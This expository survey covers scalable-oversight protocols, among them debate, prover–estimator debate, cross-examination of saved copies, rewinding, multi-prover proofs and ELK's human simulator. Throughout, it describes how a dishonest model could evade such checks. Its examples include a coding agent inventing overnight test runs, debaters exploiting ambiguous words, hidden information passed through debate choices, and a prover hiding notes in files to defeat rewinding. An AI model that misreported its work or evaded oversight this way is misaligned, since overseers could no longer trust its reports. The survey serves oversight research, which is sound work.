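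They concluded that debate can establish only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. This reduces debate's reach from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose proofs a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify. They also pointed out that experts can often be justified in being 90% confident of a claim without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A model's knowledge may be similar, in which case the judge can't tell its sound intuitions from an obfuscated argument.

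### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the opponent of having to find the flaw. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The prover, which defends the answer, breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, its opponent, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. These probabilities can depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
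3. The judge's side of the protocol checks whether the new probabilities fit the estimator's earlier probability for the claim above. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of an inconsistency and loses if it predicted the wrong direction.
4. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it considers most mistaken, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the protocol compares this judgement with the estimator's probability.

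The rewards grow from round to round, so an estimator that lies early and tells the truth later loses more than it gained.

In the example with four subclaims per claim, suppose one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 25% chance of being false and add that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its view that the main claim is false. The prover contests one of the four and splits it into four more, and the estimator gives each new subclaim a 6.25% chance of being false. By the tenth level, that chance is less than one in a million. The person judging the last claim will almost certainly find it true, but the prover gains almost nothing because the estimator had already said it was very likely true. In ordinary debate, the same verdict would have won the whole argument for the dishonest side.

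The drawback is that an honest prover can no longer use arguments in which small errors add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's probability by less than ρε. Their main theorem uses ρ = ½. An argument that depends on four subclaims all being true fails this test. If the estimator lowers each subclaim from 100% to 99% and treats them as independent, the main claim falls to about 96%, roughly four times the change in each subclaim. An argument that requires only two of three independent pieces of evidence is much more stable. Lowering the probability of each piece from 100% to 90% lowers the conclusion's only to 97.2%.

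Without stability, a dishonest estimator could deny a true claim by being slightly wrong about every subclaim, and the prover would gain too little from any one of these errors to win. An unstable argument can make an honest prover lose the debate, but it doesn't help a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make arguments stable by taking a majority vote over many pieces of independent evidence. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, the vote can support a false conclusion.

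Their proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but it doesn't show how to train one. The construction improves the estimator in steps by comparing it with the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2²ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 256 for four subclaims and about a trillion for twenty. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the estimator needs access to the same knowledge as the prover. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Irving says that a stronger prover could construct arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

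In the same discussion, Beth Barnes praises the formal work but doesn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes says the protocol doesn't solve the examples in *Debate update*, and that stability excludes any proof in which every step has to be right. Obfuscation might still be rare in practice. For instance, the honest debaters in the early experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have found sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agrees, and says later experiments were too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

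### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns the choice of subclaim to the opponent but lets it choose at random. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has more than a 25% chance of contesting a false statement, even if it knows nothing about the papers.

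If the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false statement could change the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets the opponent win outright by showing that an argument is too fragile.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ (unrelated to the ρ above), calculated from how the subclaims support the claim. If the opponent picks a subclaim at random with suitable weights, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. After d levels, it reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With 99 subclaims per claim, three levels and ρ = 4, the argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one. About 190 debates are then enough for a 95% chance of reaching a false claim at least once. This guarantee holds for every question,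 and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

For four subclaims that must all be true, ρ is also 4. Over ten levels, the guaranteed chance is 1 in 1,048,576, the same as for uniformly random choice. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if people's judgements are the only source of information about the claims at the bottom. The bound does not rule out better results from opponents that themselves know something about which branch is weak. Without such knowledge, protocols still cannot handle long chains of steps that must all be right, as Barnes and Christiano feared.

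### Neural interactive proofs

A verifier can sometimes do without an opponent by asking the right questions itself. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures, so that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which network the result came from. A capable prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes this classical protocol among its tasks for language-model agents.

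In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained neural networks to work out such questions for themselves. The verifier learned from correctly labelled examples and then had to judge new cases. Hammond and Adam-Day compared five main protocols, and the last column of the table gives the class of problems each can decide in theory. The class NEXP allows exponentially long proofs.

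| Protocol | Provers | Exchange with the verifier | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract decision problem | One | One message from the prover, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, competing | One message, then a verdict | MA |
| Debate | Two, competing | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several rounds of questions | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two, unable to communicate | Several rounds of questions | NEXP |

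They also designed versions in which the verifier learns only whether the answer is correct, which could help prevent someone from copying a model by questioning it.

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points had the same structure, a task too hard for it alone. When it could question a single prover, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. The verifier only needs to pick a point in one network and ask for the corresponding point in the other. Debate and the multi-prover version brought no improvement, probably because this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. In the abstract decision problem, the verifier can't ask anything.

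The second experiment used Python programs, half of which had a subtle bug that typically changed about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The neural interactive proof and its multi-prover version did best, improving accuracy by around 11%. The multi-prover version also produced the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

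Part of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. Training kept only the verifier's correct guesses, which strengthened its initial tendency to reject programs, both in debate and when it worked alone. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by sometimes replacing the verifier's guess with the right answer. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, while average accuracy changed little for the interactive protocols and fell for some of them. Persistent errors became rarer under every protocol, and debate did particularly well on that measure.

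### Whether models can learn to play

A protocol that rewards honesty when both sides play well is useful only if training produces models that play well. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this for prover–estimator debate. They trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger language models judged the final claims.

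Guan and Hou report that the models settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or no longer giving useful information. Their measurements mostly show that the models failed to learn. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little connection to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator rated nearly all of them at around 50%.

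They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training adjusts a model, and argue that this problem is more fundamental than model size. But they also list small models, short debates and unreliable verdicts as likely causes, and the models they used were far weaker than the best models of 2026. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment confirms that training can fail to find a good strategy even when one exists, but it provides little evidence about how capable models would play.

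More encouragingly, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, in training with feedback from AI models, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's judgements but not those of weaker models. This is a problem for training that relies on weaker models to avoid the expense of human judges.

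*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what debaters can learn from verdicts when they don't know the judge's standards in advance. After each debate, the debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer. The paper constructs a case in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters can be wrong half the time no matter how long they continue.

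The case contains one question whose answer the debaters can learn from a single verdict, and many others on which the defender can't avoid losing half its debates. Lechner and colleagues assume that each opposed debater minimises its worst-case regret, where regret means losses beyond the unavoidable ones. A defender that guesses at random forever on the easy question loses no more than it would on the hard ones, so its strategy is still optimal by this standard. Opposition can therefore fail even when both debaters meet a reasonable standard, though it need not fail for every pair, since a defender could also learn the easy answer.

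Lechner and colleagues also calculate how many mistakes wrong verdicts can cause. Let d be the debate learning dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of questions can force on the best cooperating debaters when the judge is always right and the debaters don't choose at random. For every d, there are cases in which k wrong verdicts force on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels eventually cause only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. Debaters can make more mistakes because they never see the correct answers and can't tell which verdict misled them. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, which is 800 when d = 10 and k = 5.

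### Questions the opponent never raised

When a defender wins the debate with a million bottom-level claims, the judge has checked only one of them. Confidence in the rest has to come from the opponent's ability to find a false one. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the main claim is false, and that true claims always win. If the opponent picks a false subclaim 90% of the time at each of the ten levels, a win for the defender lowers that chance only to about 22%. If the opponent picks correctly half the time, it stays at almost exactly 30%. For a single debate to lower it to 1%, the opponent would need to pick correctly about 99.8% of the time at each level.

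Repeating the debate helps if the opponent's mistakes are independent. Ten wins against the opponent that picks correctly 90% of the time would then reduce the suspicion to about 0.6%. But if the opponent misses the same flaw every time, the later debates add no evidence. A judge therefore needs to know how often the opponent finds flaws in arguments of the same kind. One way to estimate this is to test the opponent on arguments with planted flaws, though this could overstate its ability because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

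*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater with several ways to win can choose among them to pass on information about an unrelated question, even when the verdict is correct.

The rules also determine which questions an opponent can raise. In a free-form debate about the drug trial with 200 patients, an opponent that understands trials can ask what effect size the defender expects. In prover–estimator debate, only the prover writes subclaims, and it might cover recruitment, cost and safety instead. The estimator can respond with probabilities but can't add the missing question. Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater contest whether the subclaims support the conclusion, so an opponent could point out the omission, but this works only if the judge can follow the explanation.

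## Questioning copies that do not know what else was asked

A model that answers questions one after another can fit each new answer to its earlier ones. In 20 Questions, for example, it can switch its secret animal from a dog to a cat if a cat also fits the answers it has already given. Detectives avoid this problem by questioning suspects in separate rooms. An examiner can do the same with a single AI model by copying it, or by rewinding it to an earlier saved state, which removes its memory of everything since then.

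### A false story told by separate copies

Suppose a coding agent claims that it ran tests overnight, when it ran none. In a single conversation, an examiner asks when the tests started and then how long they took, and the agent makes up 1:10 and 40 minutes. When the examiner asks when they finished, the agent only has to add 40 minutes to 1:10.

Now suppose the examiner puts each question to a separate copy. The first copy picks one of six start times at random, from 1:00 to 1:25 in steps of five minutes. The second picks one of six durations, from 30 to 55 minutes. The third must name a finishing time without knowing either answer. Its best guess is 1:55, which is right for six of the 36 combinations, so the three answers are consistent at most one time in six.

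This assumes that the copies improvise independently. Copies of one model may invent the same story, and if the agent worked out the whole story before the examiner copied it, all three answers will match. Separate questioning still stops the agent from changing the story to suit the questions, though it doesn't prove that the story is true. If the agent has settled on 1:10 to 1:50, every copy has to keep to those times, and the examiner can look for a fact that conflicts with them, such as a log showing that the server was off until 1:30.

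### Cross-examination in debate

In a debate, a word's meaning can shift in the same way as the agent's story. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. But dishonest debaters could often avoid giving precise answers. When the rules made each round focus on one claim from the round before, these debaters exploited words with more than one meaning.

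One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean two things in this argument.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
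| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. But the debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if the opponent disputed the increase, or both if the opponent disputed the spill. The 250-character limit on each argument left little room to explain the switch to a judge.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. As Barnes and Christiano explain, this copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. The opponent asks it whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the opponent disputes the spill. If it says yes, the opponent disputes the increase in displacement. If it gives inconsistent answers or evades the question, the opponent can quote its responses to the judge. The questioning happens outside the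 main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that the opponent chooses to quote.

In another example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the count of two is right, but the debater must have counted 5 twice to reach a total of five. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left, so the count of two is wrong. A saved copy has to choose one meaning before it knows which mistake the opponent will point out.

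Cross-examination can also hold a debater to something much longer than a definition. Suppose a debater makes a false claim about the result of a million-step computation, and the computer's memory at each step is too large for the judge to read. The opponent wants to find the bad step by bisection, but the debater can give only a rough description of the memory at the halfway point. Of the many exact states that fit this description, some follow from the starting state and others lead to the claimed result, so the debater can defend whichever half the opponent disputes.

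With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy saved at the start for any digit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. If its answers are consistent, they form a complete record of the computation, which must contain a wrong step because the result is false. The opponent steers the debate to that step, and the judge compares a few digits. If the answers vary, the opponent can repeat a question until two answers conflict.

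In theory, questioning saved copies extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. It doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because a saved copy can't locate the flaw either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination" for their protocol in which the defender writes out every step. That protocol needs no copies, because the defender can't change steps already in writing, but it works only if the computation is short enough to write out.

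Barnes and colleagues could not copy their human debaters, so they needed substitutes for the copies. One was to backtrack when an answer surprised the opponent. Both sides returned to the original statement, the debater settled on an answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could backtrack forever. Another idea was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement. This would reward debaters for writing clear notes about what they meant, but Barnes and colleagues had not yet tested it.

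Barnes and colleagues also worried about how models would behave in training. A dishonest debater benefits if its opponent can't predict its answers, but its own copies have to agree. These aims conflict when the opponent is a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates can't coordinate in secret and lose if they make different moves. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, in which case training could produce strange or unstable behaviour.

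### Provers that cannot communicate

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs in 1988. In these proofs, several provers agree on a strategy and then answer a verifier's questions without communicating with each other. Unlike debaters, the provers are all on the same side, and all of them may be lying. The verifier can check answers to any problem in PSPACE with one prover and any problem in NEXP with two.

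Separate provers let the verifier check a proof that is far too long to read. Suppose a proof has a trillion digits, written so that the verifier can detect a false claim by reading 100 of them. A single prover could invent each digit when asked for it, to fit its earlier answers. With two provers, the verifier asks the first for all 100 digits and the second for one of those, picked at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its possible answers amount to a fixed proof. If any of the first prover's digits differ from this proof, there is at least a 1 in 100 chance that the verifier asked the second prover about a digit that differs.

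That chance is small, so the verifier needs many runs. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prove that if a fixed proof of a false claim passes with probability at most s, and the verifier reads q digits, then the two provers can pass with probability at most

1 − (1 − s)/q.

With s = 1/3 and q = 100, this is 99.3%, and the verifier needs about 450 runs to bring it below 5%.

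Rewinding avoids this loss. The verifier asks a single prover for each digit, and between questions it restores the prover to the moment when the prover fixed the proof. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the bound stays at 1/3, and three runs bring it below 4%. Guan and colleagues also show that one rewound prover can replace any number of separate ones.

Another limitation of the classical results for one and two provers is that they need a formula for every step of the computation, so that they can turn it into polynomials and test these at random points. Nobody has a formula for an expert's judgement, so researchers model the expert as an oracle, a black box that the verifier can question but can't look inside. An oracle can also represent a database, such as the web. Unlike the classical results, debate "relativizes", which means that it works with every oracle.

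### Results that survive some wrong answers

Debate gains this advantage by assuming that one of the two models argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this assumption especially worrying and look for a proof that needs only one prover, which may be dishonest.

No such proof can work efficiently for every computation. Suppose an expert makes a million yes-or-no judgements, and the result is whether the number of yeses is odd. A single false judgement changes the result, so a verifier would have to check them all.

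Chen and colleagues therefore consider ε-robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. With a million judgements and ε = 1%, a false result requires more than 10,000 false answers, and random checks will soon find one. In some computations, later questions depend on earlier answers, so a false answer can also change the later questions. Under the definition, a later answer then counts as false only if it is wrong for the question the oracle actually received.

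They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few judgements doesn't mean much. The overseer can also make a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

But this doesn't help much when every part of something has to be right, as in one of their own examples, a legal contract. Suppose the contract has 200 passages, nine people judge each one, and the majority decides. If everyone agrees that every passage is correct, changing five of the 1,800 answers, all about the same passage, is enough to change the verdict on the whole contract. The verdict is therefore guaranteed to hold only if at most four answers change, so ε is about 0.22%. A single run of Guan and colleagues' protocol, described below, would check 807 judgements, about four times as many as one person would make by reading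 the whole contract.

Chen and colleagues give protocols for robust computations. One works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation. Another is much faster but relies on cryptography. The prover sends a hash, a short fingerprint of its full list of questions and answers, and proves that this list leads to the claimed result. It can't change an entry without changing the fingerprint, unless it can break the hash. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 200 for ε = 1%, and puts those questions to the oracle.

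They also have a protocol that needs no robustness if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding its questions and another encoding its answers. If any answer is wrong, the second polynomial differs from the true one, and two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible points, a check at one random point misses the difference less than once in ten trillion times.

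The verifier therefore has to ask the oracle only one question, but the random point usually doesn't correspond to any real question. A database extended with a polynomial still has a well-defined answer at that point, but a lawyer can't judge a passage that doesn't exist.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues' protocol also checks robust computations, but it uses rewinding instead of cryptography. They give the example of training a model to decide which laws a company has broken, based on hundreds of pages of records. An expert could check each decision by reading everything, but this would be far too expensive for a single training example. Their protocol works as follows:

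1. The prover runs the computation and records every oracle answer and intermediate step. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which spreads the information so that any two different records differ in many positions. The prover fixes the encoded record but doesn't send it.
2. The verifier reads a few positions, with further help from the prover, to check that the record is close to a valid one. A valid record follows the rules of the computation and ends in the claimed result, but the oracle answers in it may still be false.
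3. The verifier picks some oracle questions at random and recovers each question and its claimed answer from the record.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the real oracle, and accepts the result only if every answer matches.

The verifier restores the prover before reading each position, so the prover can't adjust one part of the record to fit what it has said about another.

Suppose the result is false but the record is valid. Robustness means that more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be false. If the verifier samples t of them, the chance that all t are true is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Guan and colleagues choose t to keep this chance below 1/6:

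t = (ln 6)/ε, rounded up.

For ε = 1%, this gives 180 samples, and the chance that they miss every error is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 0.164. The number of samples is the same whether the computation uses a hundred thousand judgements or a hundred billion. There is also a chance of up to 1/12 that an invalid record passes, and up to 1/12 that the prover misreports part of a valid one. A false result therefore passes a single run with probability at most 1/3. Three runs use 540 samples and reduce this to at most 1/27.

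Avoiding cryptography means that the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power and doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues point out that AI is casting doubt on such assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 against the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about hard problems. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, though the attack depends on those results being correct.

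Rewinding can also save time. Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system for ordinary computations without an oracle, and their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the original, partly because it doesn't have to hash the proof. The adapted system also needs a smaller security margin, because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees it. In the original system, a cheating prover can retry in private until it gets favourable challenges.

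### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that receives only six pixels of an image, the same design as the judge in Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. For each image, they took between 256 and about 67 million (2²⁶) random selections of six pixels, which they call views. The computation queried the classifier on whether each view showed a given digit, and returned yes if more than half of the answers were yes.

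The chance of accepting a false result was set to about one in a trillion. The table gives medians over about 50 images, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

| Views in the computation | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to run it directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46× | 117× |
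| 1,048,576 | 76 | 238 microseconds | 4.0× | 65× |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39× | 59× |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12× | 59× |

The verifier needed about 76 queries at every size, but saved time only for computations with more than about seven million views. Direct evaluation was unusually fast here because the researchers had stored all the classifier's answers in advance and could look up each one in a fraction of a nanosecond. The number of queries matters more when the oracle is slow. If an expert needed one minute per answer, 67 million answers would take about 128 years without a break, while 80 would take 80 minutes.

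The verifier needed so few queries because the computations were very robust, with a median ε of about 0.31. With ε = 1%, it would need about 2,800 queries for the same certainty. Guan and colleagues selected images for which ε was at least 1/8 at the smallest size, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks are this robust.

It also doesn't show that the prover was useful. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. A prover is necessary when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations did neither.

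### From circuits to open-ended questions

The protocol assumes that the prover can consult the oracle without limit. If the oracle is a human expert, a real model would have to predict most of the expert's answers instead, and the verifier rejects the result after a single mismatch. If ε is 1% and an honest model predicts the expert correctly 99% of the time, it would pass all 180 checks only about 16% of the time. Allowing a few mismatches wouldn't solve this, because a false result might require only slightly more than 1% of the answers to be false, and the verifier could hardly tell the two cases apart. The protocol also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, which an expert may not do.

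For most computations, the verifier also has to read the full description once in advance, which takes time roughly proportional to the description's length. This preprocessing is worthwhile if the verifier then checks the same computation on many inputs. The digit experiment avoided it only because its computations consisted of identical blocks.

Rewinding requires control over everything the model can remember, because the guarantee fails if a cheating prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A coding agent might save a note to a file or send a message to another model, then retrieve it after the verifier has restored the agent's own state. The saved state also has to include any random numbers the model uses. An outside auditor who can reach a model only through a company's servers would have to trust the company to restore it properly. Guan and colleagues also count saving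 and restoring as taking no work, but restoring a real model means copying its state, and the protocol does this before every query.

The biggest gap is between the formal computations these protocols check and open-ended questions. Chen and colleagues' verifier has an exact description of the computation but is too weak to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the verifier has no such description, as when people train a model on a task they can't do themselves. To apply these protocols to the drug trial with 200 patients, someone would first have to write down a procedure that turns individual judgements about the drug, the disease and the budget into a number of patients.

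An examiner can still use rewinding without such a procedure. After the model recommends a trial of 200 patients, the examiner restores it to the moment before the question and asks for the expected effect size. The model can't adjust its answer to fit the recommendation, because the recommendation is no longer in its context. If it answers 0.2 standard deviations, which would normally require a much larger trial, the examiner has found an apparent contradiction that the model might have hidden in a single conversation. However, the examiner still has to think of asking about the effect size.

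## Answers that agree with one another and are false

Even if an examiner thought of every related question and found that all of a model's answers agreed, the answers could still be false. A model that says whatever a particular person would believe can pass every consistency check, as long as that person's beliefs are consistent.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, would look just as good. People therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor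 has worked out. The argument that this may fail goes as follows:

1. The predictor has information about the tampering. Otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People can label answers reliably only in situations they understand, so the reporter learns from those.
3. Two kinds of reporter fit these labels equally well. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.
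4. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.
5. The two reporters differ when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases.
6. Nothing in the data therefore ensures that training produces the translator.

If a fake diamond would fool the viewer, the simulator reports that the diamond is on its pedestal. It also reports that nobody has stolen it and that the owner has no reason to call the police. For a given video V, its answer to any question A is

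P(A given V), according to the person.

If the person's probabilities are coherent, these answers satisfy the negation rule, Bayes' rule and every other law of probability. An arbitrageur betting against them could not guarantee a profit. The direct translator's answers satisfy the same laws but assign different probabilities.

Real people aren't this coherent, so a simulator that copied someone's hasty judgements would contradict itself, and an examiner could catch it. Christiano and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which the reporter uses human concepts but reasons with them as well as it can.

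### Comparing answers across situations

Christiano and colleagues considered consistency checks as a remedy. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera in two nearly identical burglaries, and the screen tears in only one of them. A human simulator would report tampering only where the tear is visible. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but an examiner who compares the two would have reason to suspect the reporter. If the examiner picks situations at random, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an exponentially large number of them, which might take more computation than answering honestly.

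They object that the reporter could learn to play the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers will pass the checks people can apply. They suspect that a winning strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people also choose between consistent stories in other ways, such as preferring simple explanations that have worked before.

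Faking consistency also has to take little work. That work depends mostly on how people think, while the work of honest translation grows with the complexity of the predictor, so faking could be easier when the predictor is complicated enough. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator uses only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. The reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, and then describe that world. Its answers vary as required, and they are consistent because they all describe the same world.

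### Making honest answers "pay for themselves"

Earlier in 2021, Paul Christiano described a slightly different version of the problem. A model that predicts the world must already contain a model of people. To mimic people, it only has to look up what they would say, whereas answering honestly requires something like a dictionary that converts its internal concepts into ordinary language. If training favours simpler models, it will therefore favour one that mimics people over one that answers honestly.

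Christiano's remedy was to have the dictionary save about as many bits elsewhere in the model as it takes to specify. Suppose the dictionary takes 8,000 bits and the lookup takes 1,000. The model gets both ways of answering, and training fills in its description of people only afterwards, on the condition that the two ways agree on the training questions. Very few descriptions would meet this condition by chance, because the people described would have to use language just as the dictionary does. The condition therefore supplies about 8,000 bits of the description. The two ways of answering take 9,000 bits to specify, so subtracting the 8,000 saved leaves a net total of 1,000, the same as for the mimic alone.

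This only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano proposed using extra recordings, several people and AI assistants to label more carefully some cases that an ordinary labeller gets wrong. A model that mimics the ordinary labeller fails on these cases, but one that mimics the careful process gets them right. The proposal therefore works only if mimicking the careful process takes more computation than answering honestly does, after subtracting the computation that honest answering saves.

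*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, lists many problems with the first step. The most serious for the original proposal is that a dishonest model can save bits in the same way. It could require its description of the world to predict one part of each training example from another part, instead of requiring its two ways of answering to agree. This might save more bits than the honest model saves.

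Testing agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, makes that trick much harder. But people don't understand every question, so the test has to exempt the ones they don't. A model can avoid the test entirely by describing people who understand nothing. The post calls this "humans with rocks for brains" and describes it as basically fatal to the revised proposal. A model could also describe people who never do anything complicated, which makes agreement easier to achieve. The post offers a partial fix for this, and suggests limiting the test to basic facts identifiable without a model of people.

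By December 2021, Christiano and colleagues had set this version aside. Even a reporter that can't reuse the predictor's model of people could learn its own model, which might still be simpler than translation.

They also explored getting better labels from someone who tampers with the camera on purpose, and who can therefore label the result correctly even if every viewer is fooled. A reporter that imitates a viewer would not match these labels. A reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of would match them, and would miss only tricks that rely on facts no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more of those facts, but perhaps not all of them with reasonable resources.

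"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a training method once it describes one plausible case in which the method fails. Its argument therefore shows that a consistently dishonest reporter is possible, not that ordinary training usually produces one. It reports that Christiano would give perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### How often agreement is wrong

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same question the same answer every time. To measure how well this tracks the truth, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from 2024, answer 14,116 maths problems eight times each. They then compared how often the answers matched one another with how often they were correct. The figures below are estimates from their published counts, and assume that they used the same cut-offs for agreement and correctness.

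| Answers that matched the most common one | Problems | Problems with no correct answer in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | About 1,400 | About 7% |
| 3 to 6 | About 5,400 | 21% |
| 2 | About 3,600 | 44% |
| 1 (all eight differed) | About 3,600 | 70% |

Sudalairaj and colleagues describe the unsolved problems in the lower three rows as cases where the model was consistently wrong. That can't be right for the 70% figure, which comes from the problems with the least agreement. When at least seven answers agreed, they were correct for 92% of problems. Agreement was therefore strong evidence of truth for this model, although these answers were still wrong about one time in 12.

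Errors of this kind may become a larger share of the total as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but that self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stay as frequent or become more so. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 50 of each. Asking the questions again could expose 80% of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's. All four types of error detection the paper tested performed poorly on self-consistent errors.

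### When truth is not the most salient pattern

Methods that look for consistent labels can settle on the wrong distinction. For example, being left-wing obeys the negation rule just as being true does. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test for this problem and two others, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

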